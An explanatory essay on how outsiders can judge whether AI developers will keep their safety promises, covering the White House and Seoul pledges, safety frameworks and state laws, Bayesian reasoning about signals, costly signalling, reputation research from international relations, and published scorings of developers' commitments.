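# Which Past Conduct Shows That an AI Developer Will Keep Its Safety Promises

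## What AI developers have promised and what counts as keeping a promise

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France also train large models. Since 2023 most of these companies have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish what they find, guard the models against theft and, in the extreme case, hold back a model they cannot make safe.

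A company's statement about its future conduct is a commitment only if outsiders could reasonably rely on it. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' safety conduct, has urged companies to explain their plans for various situations but to distinguish those plans from binding commitments.

Regulators, employees, customers and rival developers all have to decide how far to rely on these promises. Regulators need to know where to look first. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's AI safety law. Employees choose whether to stay and whether to trust management with their concerns. Customers build products on models whose testing they cannot repeat. Some safety measures are expensive for one company and do little good unless every company adopts them,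 so AI Lab Watch suggests that a developer promise to act if it gets assurance that all the others will. That works only if developers can tell which assurances to trust.

### The pledges, the frameworks and the laws

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023 have eight points, including red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and publishing reports on new models. Where a point mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than the company's current best. The companies intended the whole list to lapse once regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, but the text leaves open whether a state law would be enough.

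Also in 2023, developers began to publish safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first proposed such documents. The first framework appeared that September, and twelve companies had one by the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. In an example from a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it, and must wait until that safeguard is ready.

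Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, including Amazon and China's Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later.

Legislators then began to require the kind of framework that companies had devised themselves. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and its core section, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires them to implement, publish and adhere to frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). In Europe, developers can follow a code of practice,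 which the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Act itself is binding, and the Commission's AI Office was to begin enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compared these texts and found that the American bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what industry already did. As a result, the American laws let each company decide much of what its duty requires. Even when a statute backs a company's framework, the company still chose the wording of the promises in it.

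### Four kinds of promise

Promises differ in how easily an outsider could catch a company breaking them.

The simplest kind of promise is to deliver a specific thing by a specific date, such as the Seoul promise to publish a framework before the summit in France. Anyone can check whether a document appeared on time, but checking whether it contains what the company promised takes much more work.

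A standing practice is something the company says it will do every time the occasion arises. Under the White House commitments, developers publish a report for each significant new public release within scope, covering the safety evaluations, the model's main limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Each release tests the promise, so evidence builds up fast. But a developer can also argue each time that the model is out of scope because it was not significant or was not more powerful than the last one.

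Another kind of promise is conditional restraint, in which a developer agrees to hold back if a specified condition is met. The Seoul signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Conditional restraint also includes pause commitments, which are promises to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards are ready. Of the twelve frameworks METR examined, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. These promises could be the most expensive for a company to keep, and they are hard to check because the developer usually runs the tests that decide whether the condition is met.

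Last, a general aim gives only a direction. The White House list has companies "prioritize research on societal risks" but sets no amount, date or baseline. A company with two people working on the subject could say it had complied, and it is hard to think of evidence that would prove it wrong.

The wording of a promise affects what would count as breaking it, as developers' commitments to pause show. OpenAI's framework, as the Carnegie Endowment quoted it in 2024, allowed deployment only of models that scored "medium" or below on risk after safeguards. Releasing a single model above that level would have broken the commitment. Google DeepMind's framework of the same period said that if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold or "implement additional protocols", so it could comply without pausing. The xAI framework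 in METR's 2025 comparison relied more on numerical benchmarks than most frameworks did, but it introduced them as thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", so xAI would not break its promise by leaving them unused.

### Six ways a promise can turn out

Developers have kept some promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had published frameworks months before the Seoul deadline. They deserve credit for this, but it is not very surprising. OpenAI had adopted its framework the year before it made the promise, as its vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, pointed out in the UK government's announcement.

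Other promises are openly broken, because anyone can see that what was promised is missing when the deadline passes. Six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) had no framework on METR's list in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. One of these companies might reply that the Seoul text concerns only models at the frontier of capability and that it trains none. That seems a weak defence, since the company knew what it built when it signed.

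A third outcome is a promise met only on a disputed reading. The White House commitments call for bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or for the inclusion of AI systems in a company's existing bug bounty programme. A year later Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch objected, in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that OpenAI's programme excluded issues with its models. A defender could argue that a bounty on the software around a chatbot meets the second option because it includes an AI system. The critic's reading looks better, given the mention of unsafe behaviour, but the wording is ambiguous. The Seoul deadline caused a similar dispute. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not met every component on time. Yet both companies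 have frameworks on METR's list. Whether they kept the promise depends on when one looks, and on whether "publish a framework" means any framework or one with all the parts that the Seoul text describes.

Companies can also revise a promise before it falls due. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that in July 2026 outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has long pressed for strong action on AI risk, said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic had revised its policy that same year. Revision is not necessarily bad faith. The Seoul text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allows companies' approaches to evolve if they explain the changes publicly. Revisions can also strengthen some commitments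 while weakening others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models, but the same entry calls on the company to reverse its backsliding on pause commitments. Judging a revision therefore requires comparing the old and new versions.

Sometimes a company never reports the outcome of a promise, which makes the promise a disappeared target. Promises to protect model weights are obvious candidates, since companies have both good and bad reasons to keep quiet about their security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on their public disclosures, and the average for weight security was 17%. Outsiders cannot tell whether a score like that reflects weak security or strong security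 that companies did not disclose.

Some promises have not yet been tested. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2024 that even the best models of the time probably could not give much help to someone trying to build catastrophic weapons. If so, no company had yet had to act on a promise to pause when its models reached that capability.

### Untested promises and clean records

An untested promise should not count as kept. Until the condition for a pause arises, a company that would honour its commitment to pause behaves exactly like one that would abandon it. Suppose a developer has made seven promises to publish documents and three to hold back models under conditions that have never arisen. If it has published all seven documents, it has a perfect record on publishing but no record on restraint, where keeping its promises would hurt it.

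A developer that withdraws a pause commitment shortly before a model would trigger it never breaks the commitment. If the person keeping score then drops the withdrawn promise from the list, developers that withdraw promises in time will have the best records. Withdrawn promises therefore have to stay on the list, marked as withdrawn.

A company can also keep its record clean by promising little. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and missed the deadline, while DeepSeek did not sign and so had no deadline to miss. DeepSeek therefore has fewer broken promises, yet both companies received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, which covers policies and practices as well as promises. Mistral disputes the grading, arguing that it penalises open models. Even if the grading is flawed, DeepSeek's lack of broken Seoul commitments is no evidence of care.

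If critics publicise only broken promises, a company's easiest way to protect itself is to make vaguer ones, writing "may" instead of "will" or replacing a deadline with an aim. That is a bad incentive, because a developer that makes twenty specific promises and breaks four may well be doing more for safety than one that makes three promises nobody could break. Laws that hold a company to its own framework create some of the same incentive, since they give its lawyers a reason to prefer loose wording. California's statute limits this by listing ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address and by requiring the developer to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Vagueness within each subject is harder to outlaw, but the EU code addresses it more directly by asking signatories to define measurable risk tiers.

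Outsiders can partly correct for this by first listing desirable actions and then recording whether each developer has stayed silent on each one, promised it or done it. Silence then appears as a gap instead of a clean record. They also have to grade the wording of each promise by asking what the company would have to do to break it. A promise that no action could break should get almost no credit, however faithfully the company says it has complied.

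This sorting only defines what to predict, which is whether a developer will keep a given promise, a narrower question than whether it is trustworthy or means well. Conduct seen today is useful evidence if it changes the probability that the developer will keep that promise later. Some promises are so easy that nearly any company would keep them, so watching one more company do so teaches an outsider very little. The evidence also depends on the promise. A developer that has published every safety report on time has provided decent evidence about its next report, but much poorer evidence about whether it would shelve a finished model while a rival prepares to release one just as good.

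## How past conduct becomes evidence about future conduct

Probability theory can be used to work out how much a company's record on some promises helps predict whether it will keep another. A company is reliable with respect to a particular promise if it would keep that promise when the time came, and unreliable otherwise. A signal is any conduct that outsiders can observe and that may help them tell reliable companies from unreliable ones.

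### Updating on a signal

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 50% is the same as odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of reliable companies that show the signal, divided by the share of unreliable companies that show it.

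An outsider might start at even odds that a company is reliable. If 90% of reliable companies and 60% of unreliable ones would publish a safety plan, the ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so seeing the company publish one raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. If the company instead pays outside auditors and lets them publish whatever they find, which 40% of reliable companies and 10% of unreliable ones would do, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 80%. Although most reliable companies never commission such an audit, it is much better evidence than the plan because so few unreliable companies commission one. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI developers, but to make even rough guesses, an outsider has to ask how many unreliable companies would have done the same thing.

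The same arithmetic applies when a signal is missing. Only 10% of reliable companies would fail to publish a plan, against 40% of unreliable ones, so a missing plan lowers the probability that a company is reliable from 50% to 20%. A missing audit lowers it only to 40%. A published plan is therefore useful mainly as a minimum requirement, since a missing plan should worry outsiders more than a published one should reassure them.

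The starting odds should come from the base rate, which is the share of comparable promises that comparable companies have kept. If one company in five keeps promises of a certain kind, the starting odds are 1 to 4, and even the audit raises them only to 1 to 1. The Seoul pledge offers a crude base rate for promises to publish a document, since ten of the sixteen original signatories had a framework on METR's list by December 2025. That rate would be a poor starting point for a promise to give up a product.

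### When signals overlap

If the company has both published a plan and commissioned an audit, and the two signals are independent, the outsider can multiply the ratios to get 6, which raises the probability to about 86%. Independence requires that, among reliable companies, those that publish a plan are no more likely than the others to commission an audit, and that the same holds among unreliable companies.

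Two pieces of evidence about a company are often not independent. Auditors need something to audit against, so perhaps every company that commissions an audit has already published a plan. In that case, the companies with both are the same as the companies with an audit, which are 40% of the reliable ones and 10% of the unreliable ones. Learning that an audited company also has a plan therefore leaves the ratio at 4 and the probability that it is reliable at 80%. An outsider who treated the two as independent and reached 86% would have counted the plan twice.

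The mistake gets worse as the number of signals grows. Five independent signals with a ratio of 1.5 each would take an outsider from 50% to 88%. But a developer might publish a framework, announce it in a press release, summarise it on its website, present it at a conference and cite it in testimony to legislators. All five signals would come from one decision, so an outsider who has seen the framework should stay at about 60%.

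Signals can also be stronger evidence together than their separate ratios suggest. Unreliable companies may pay for a plan or an audit but rarely for both. If the two signals were independent, 6% of unreliable companies would do both. If only 1% do, compared with 36% of reliable companies, the ratio for the pair is 36, and the probability that a company doing both is reliable is 97%. So it helps to look for combinations of signals that an unreliable company would find hard to afford.

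### Four ways for a signal to cost something

Unreliable companies will send a signal if it is easy to produce and outsiders reward it. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argued that AI companies' statements of ethical commitment signal ethical intent only if the companies that make them behave better. Rosenstock also raised the problem of gaming, in which companies learn what outsiders reward and produce it just to get the reward. If unreliable companies discover that they can hire friendly auditors, and the share of them commissioning audits rises from 10% to 30%, the ratio of reliable companies' audit rate to unreliable companies' falls from 4 to 1.3. An audit then raises the probability that a company is reliable only from 50% to 57%.

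Expense can make a signal harder to fake, but only if it deters companies that don't intend to keep their promises. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a study of how states signal their intentions, Yoder (2026) writes that a credible signal must be costly to a dishonest sender, though not necessarily to an honest one. A signal that costs both the same may show only which companies have more money.

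Scholars of international relations had long recognised two kinds of costly signal. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) identified two more by distinguishing when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender later does. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, then applied all four to AI.

A sender ties its hands when it makes a promise that it will be penalized for breaking. CSET's example is a public commitment to test and evaluate AI models. This is the ideal signal in one respect, because an honest company expects no penalty. But in experiments Yoder reviewed, audiences punished leaders less for breaking reassurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish them at all. A safety promise is a reassurance, and a developer that breaks one is penalized only if customers, employees, regulators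 or courts act. California's requirement that large developers comply with their own frameworks could therefore make those frameworks better signals.

Sunk costs are money or time that the sender has already spent and cannot get back, whatever it does next. Anthropic's delay of its chatbot Claude in 2022 fits, since the company could not recover the lost months. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner list large investments in facilities for testing AI, as well as licensing and registration requirements. Such requirements may work as a signal from a government, but a requirement that the law imposes on every developer does not help distinguish one developer from another.

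Instalment costs are costs the sender will pay in the future whether or not it keeps its word. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an instalment cost. For AI, CSET suggests long-term verification of AI systems and tools that track how chips in data centres are used. But a sender may be able to stop paying, which weakens the signal. When a company announces a five-year programme of outside verification, it is making another promise, and outsiders have to judge whether it will still be funding the programme in year four.

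Reducible costs, the least intuitive of the four, are costs that the sender takes on now but can offset later by doing what it said it would do. Quek compares this to someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. The packing is wasted effort unless the person leaves, and it also makes leaving easier. CSET's example is investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand. A developer that has promised to inspect its models before release, and has already paid for the means to do it, has less left to spend on keeping the promise. So outsiders might ask how much a developer still has to spend to keep its promise. A company that has built and tested a safeguard before needing it is more likely to keep its promise than one that has only budgeted for it.

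CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender loses something if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands and reducible costs, but it does not really fit the other two, where the sender loses something either way. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions on safety research may have shown that it cares about safety, but that money is gone whether or not it keeps its next promise.

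Quek also tested how observers react to the four kinds of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. Each person saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat. All four kinds made the threat more credible at 10, but only the reducible kind did at 2. This suggests that even a small cost should sway observers when the sender recovers it by keeping its word. However, the experiment measured what people find convincing and could not check whether they were right, and its deliberately simple scenario included no history between the countries.

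Some conduct is hard to interpret even when everyone agrees on how much the developer gave up. Yoder notes that the receiver of a reassuring signal often cannot tell which goal motivated it. A developer that keeps its model weights secret may be worried about terrorists or about competitors. If the motive is commercial, the secrecy is poor evidence about what the company will do when safety and revenue conflict.

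### Why small kept promises say little about large ones

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models how to decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. A sender repeatedly gives information to a receiver, who has to act on it. The sender may be a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. After each round the receiver finds out whether the information was true, so a lie exposes the enemy and ends its influence. The enemy therefore weighs what it would gain by lying now against what it could gain later by keeping the receiver's trust. It gives up little by telling the truth when the stakes are low, and doing so earns trust that it may later exploit by lying when the stakes are high.

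A sensible receiver knows this, and so does not become fully confident after a run of small truths. Small truths carry some information only because some enemies lie before the stakes are high. If every enemy waited until then, friends and enemies would behave identically in the meantime, and the small truths would carry no information.

The argument applies to AI companies even though they are not enemies of the public in Sobel's sense. Most of them presumably want both to be safe and to make money. The argument requires only that what a company wants differs from what it promised, and that some of its promises have much higher stakes than others.

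Suppose a developer has kept ten promises that each cost it about $1 million. It has also promised to shelve a new model if the safeguards are not ready, which would cost it $1 billion. A reliable developer, by definition, would shelve the model, and an unreliable one would not. But unreliable developers value their reputation at between $50 million and $500 million, so they have every reason to keep a $1 million promise. Suppose that, with occasional slips, reliable developers keep 99% of such small promises and unreliable ones keep 97%. Each kept promise then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.02 in favor of reliability. If the ten promises are treated as independent, the ratio for the whole record is about 1.23, which raises an outsider's probability that the developer is reliable from 50% to 55%.

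Laplace's rule of succession, a simpler method, gives a much higher estimate than 55%. It predicts the next result from a run of similar ones by adding one success and one failure to the record. After ten kept promises out of ten, that makes 11 out of 12, or 92%. The entire difference arises because the formula treats the eleventh promise like the first ten, even though keeping it costs a thousand times as much.

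Suppose that instead of the ten cheap promises, the developer keeps one that costs $200 million. Among reliable companies, 99% would do the same, but only a third of unreliable companies value their reputation enough to do so. The ratio is 3, so the probability that the developer is reliable rises from 50% to 75%, a much larger increase than the ten cheap promises produced.

When a promise is easy to keep, breaking it is stronger evidence about a company than keeping it. In this example, reliable companies break 1% of their small promises and unreliable ones break 3%, so a single breach has a likelihood ratio of one third and lowers the probability that a company is reliable from 50% to 25%. That figure depends heavily on the guess about how often companies slip. If careless but well-meaning companies miss deadlines about as often as cynical ones do, a missed deadline is evidence of little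 more than poor organisation. Even so, a company that won't keep an easy promise gives outsiders reason to doubt its harder ones.

Sobel's model also gives grounds for trust. It explains how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts, since even a badly motivated party will behave well while its reputation is worth more than the gain from a betrayal. Someone who only needs next quarter's safety report does not have to care why the company publishes it. But a badly motivated company will break a promise once the gain exceeds the value of its reputation, and a record of keeping small promises does not show how large that gain would have to be.

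Past conduct is weaker evidence when a company's position changes. Yoder argues that a rising state has reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever its real goals, because stronger states could punish it. Its good behaviour under constraint may predict little about what it will do once it has more power. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, when American observers knew that even a China with hostile aims would have had strong reasons to cooperate. A young AI developer that needs the goodwill of regulators, investors and recruits is in a similar position, and its early conduct may be a poor guide to what it does once it is the less dependent side.

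The kind of reputation a company builds also matters. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) models a patient player who learns something private about its payoffs, announces what it intends to do and then acts. The player's reputation is for honesty rather than for any particular action. On that view, a developer could say well in advance that it will not pause, and then not pause, without harming its reputation for honesty. Outsiders could believe its announcements and still have no reason to expect restraint.

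### Past actions or present interests

If a company's current stakes matter enough, perhaps outsiders should ignore its record and ask only what it stands to gain today. Scholars of war and diplomacy have debated a similar question for decades. During the Cold War, the strategist Thomas Schelling argued that a country that backed down in one place would invite challenges elsewhere. He judged that the loss of 30,000 American lives in Korea was "undoubtedly worth it" for what it taught Soviet leaders to expect. The debate is about resolve, a state's willingness to risk war to get what it wants.

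Several scholars searched the archives for leaders who reasoned as Schelling expected and found surprisingly few. Jonathan Mercer studied a series of crises before the First World War in *Reputation and international politics*, and also examined the Korean War. In a passage quoted in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel, 2013), Mercer reports that leaders did worry about their reputations but that their worries were often mistaken. When North Korea attacked in 1950, for instance, the American secretary of state Dean Acheson was certain that his country's credibility was at stake. Mercer's explanation is psychological. Leaders attribute an adversary's firmness to its character, but they attribute its backing down to circumstances and so do not expect it to back down next time.

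In *The Credibility of Power*, Daryl Press examines the appeasement of Hitler, the case that most people would cite against this view. He argues that German leaders in the 1930s judged British and French threats by whether the two countries had the power to act and enough of an interest in doing so, not by whether they had kept earlier commitments. Press found the same pattern among American policymakers facing the Soviet Union.

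The best-known reply is statistical. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) uses a dataset of 2,332 militarised incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001. It counts a country as having a bad reputation if the country had yielded in a dispute without using force, and lets that reputation fade to nothing over ten years. A country that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in the past decade. Part of that gap arose because some countries get into more disputes than others, but with this controlled for, the country was still more than twice as likely to face a challenge. Countries with no military victory in the past decade were also 50% more likely to face a challenge than countries that had won one the year before.

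Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also explain why the archives might be misleading. A leader who has watched a rival back down may conclude that the rival cares little about the issue, and afterwards mention only that weak interest, not the episode that revealed it. On this account, Press's opposition between past actions and present interests is partly false, because people learn others' interests partly from their past actions. Reputation should also have most of its effect before a crisis, when leaders are deciding whether to start one, because once it has begun they have troop movements and negotiations to study.

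In War on the Rocks' *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016), the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objected that the statistics measure whether a country won or lost its last dispute, not what other leaders thought of its resolve. The results might show only that countries that are good at winning get challenged less. This is a good reason to doubt that the statistics measure reputation, but a weaker reason to doubt the narrower claim that past outcomes help to predict later events.

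Pfundstein Chamberlain also distinguished between willingness to start something and willingness to accept the losses that follow. A good record on the first may be weak evidence of the second. The United States carried out every threat of this kind that it made in crises between 1945 and 2007, yet most of those it made after the Cold War failed. In 2003 Saddam Hussein believed that the Americans would attack, but he resisted because he doubted that they would accept the casualties needed to overthrow him. The distinction applies well to companies. A developer can run every safety test it promised and still balk at a six-month delay when one goes badly.

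The debate has since shifted somewhat towards the view that reputation matters. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review article in the journal World Politics, describes recent books as a step towards consensus on its importance and credits them with clarifying when it matters most. Reputation seems to matter more when the past and present disputes are similar. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country that had backed down over territory the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Backing down over something else had a far smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Countries that had only watched a dispute also reacted less than the one that had won the concession. A change of leader did not erase the effect of having backed down.

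All of this research is about whether leaders use past actions to judge one another, not whether they are right to do so. The Falklands War shows the difference. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) cites the war as a case where reputation mattered. Judging by Britain's conduct from the Suez crisis of 1956 to its abandonment of Rhodesia, Argentina's foreign minister concluded that Britain would negotiate. So Argentina invaded, and Britain fought. Britain's record had shaped Argentina's decision, as the paper argues, but it had also led to a wrong prediction, because the British did not think of the islands as one more colony. An outsider who had considered only how much Britain cared about the Falklands might have predicted its response better.

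A sensible way to predict an AI developer's conduct is to estimate what the company cares about from its record, then check that estimate against what it stands to gain or lose this time. The closer a past case is to the present one, the more weight it deserves. If a company once withheld a model at real sacrifice, that is decent evidence that it would withhold another if necessary, though even this may mislead if its incentives have changed a great deal since.

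### Who signs in the first place

Some of the record consists of pledges that a company signed and then honoured, but the company might have done the same thing without them. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) examines this possibility for Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's agreement. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. Earlier work by Beth Simmons had found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions, which seemed to show that the treaty was effective.

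Von Stein looked at what countries did before they signed, using data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, beginning about four years before they signed. With other observable differences held constant, their behaviour in those four years was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. This is partly because the IMF generally urged members to remove their restrictions before signing. Von Stein also tried to allow for causes that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's real commitment to open markets, and concluded that signing itself did little to constrain states, apart from whatever had led them to sign.

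Simmons and Hopkins (2005) disputed this in the same issue of the journal. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, they argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. The governments that sign are those that expect to comply, and signing makes them try harder because they have staked their reputation on it. Some may have dropped their restrictions before signing because they planned to sign, in which case the treaty partly caused that change too. Simmons and Hopkins also found technical faults in von Stein's model, which put the effect at 13 points against Simmons's original 27. They showed that most of the gap came from modelling choices unrelated to selection, such as how to treat the passage of time. Accounting for selection alone reduced the estimate only from about 14 points to 10 in the first year after a country's last restriction. When they compared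 signatories with similar countries that had not signed, they got an effect close to the original one.

Their reply makes it hard to believe that the treaty did nothing, but both sides accept that selection occurred. Selection clearly happens with AI pledges too. OpenAI had its framework before it made its Seoul promise, so its compliance is no evidence that the promise changed anything.

Some companies that sign a pledge would have complied anyway, and how much this matters depends on what the outsider wants to know. A government deciding whether to organise another round of pledges needs to know whether pledges change conduct, which it can't learn from those companies. Someone who only wants to predict what a signatory will do can treat a signature as good evidence of reliability, provided that mostly reliable companies sign. The IMF screened for this by discouraging countries from signing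 until they had removed their restrictions. If anyone screened the Seoul signatories in that way, it did not work very well, given how many of them missed the deadline.

Even good screening selects for conditions at the time of signing, and those can change. In von Stein's data, countries had the fewest restrictions in the year they signed, and restrictions gradually increased again about two years later. A company that signs a testing pledge when the tests take two weeks and no rival is close may be sincere. But if the same tests take three months two years later, and a competitor is about to launch, the signature is not evidence of what the company will do.

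## Published plans and signed pledges

Researchers have checked the 2023 White House commitments more thoroughly than any other AI pledge. Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that signed (fifteen in 2023, and Apple in July 2024) on what each had disclosed by the end of 2024.

Wang and colleagues split the pledge's eight points into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from its wording. The point about societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, giving 1 if the company's own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described and 0 if they did not. The two agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest. That is a lot of disagreement about a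 text that companies were supposed to be able to follow, and the team blames much of it on ambiguous wording.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did best where the pledge required little of them. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which a company selling a model would do anyway. The average for watermarking and other ways to mark AI-made sound and images was 92%, partly because companies with no audio or image models got full marks. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67%, while eleven companies scored zero, though some of those eleven hardly develop models and so have little to guard.

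### What the White House scores measure

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses so that companies would control their own scores. But except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof of what they had done, so a company that kept a promise without publishing proof would have scored zero for it.

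The method can also overrate a company. In 2024 Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's internal testing through in one week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. The method could not lower OpenAI's score for conduct like this. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. OpenAI's 83% is a better measure of how well it documents its safety work than of the work itself.

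The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, well above the 45% average of the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. This would be the same kind of selection that von Stein found among IMF members.

But a company's score may depend less on when it signed than on whether it is a big developer with a safety staff and plenty of documents. Six of the seven early signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and those six got the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, signed just as early but scored 37%, the same as four of the companies that signed in September. Inflection is only one company, though, so its score doesn't settle the matter.

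The study also can't show whether signing made any difference, because it scored no companies that had refused to sign. It does provide a rough base rate: more than a year after the first companies signed a public pledge to the White House, the average signatory could document keeping about half of it.

### Grading the plans themselves

A safety framework should be better evidence than a shared pledge, because each company writes its own and can say exactly what it will do. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve frameworks to test how far companies had done this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

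Those industries have had decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Comparing the companies with one another is more revealing. A company that copied the best existing framework for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting what others have already written.

The most important finding for prediction is that the frameworks are vaguely worded. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development. Thresholds often depend on words like "severe" that have no defined measurement, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies also tend to promise to develop a safeguard without saying what it will be. As a result, Stelling and colleagues say, outsiders have trouble predicting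 a company's decisions and may be unable to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

Governance, meaning who decides and who checks, had the largest gap between the best practice (75%) and the median (20%). Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A company has less excuse for leaving out a risk officer than for leaving out a numerical risk estimate, because other industries have appointed risk officers for years, while measuring the danger of a new kind of model is a hard scientific problem.

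Stelling and colleagues graded documents, but a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to cover practice as well. The Summer 2026 edition rates nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, press reports, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores, using the American scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

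The table puts the results from the Future of Life Institute next to the White House scores from Wang and colleagues.

| Developer | Overall grade, mid-2026 | Grade for safety framework, mid-2026 | White House pledge score, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | 80% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | 77% (Google) |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | 67% |
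| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) | D- (0.88) | D- | did not sign |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | did not sign |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | did not sign |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | did not sign |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | did not sign |

The index's own text gives OpenAI a C+ for the same 2.28, so nobody should make much of the difference between those two grades.

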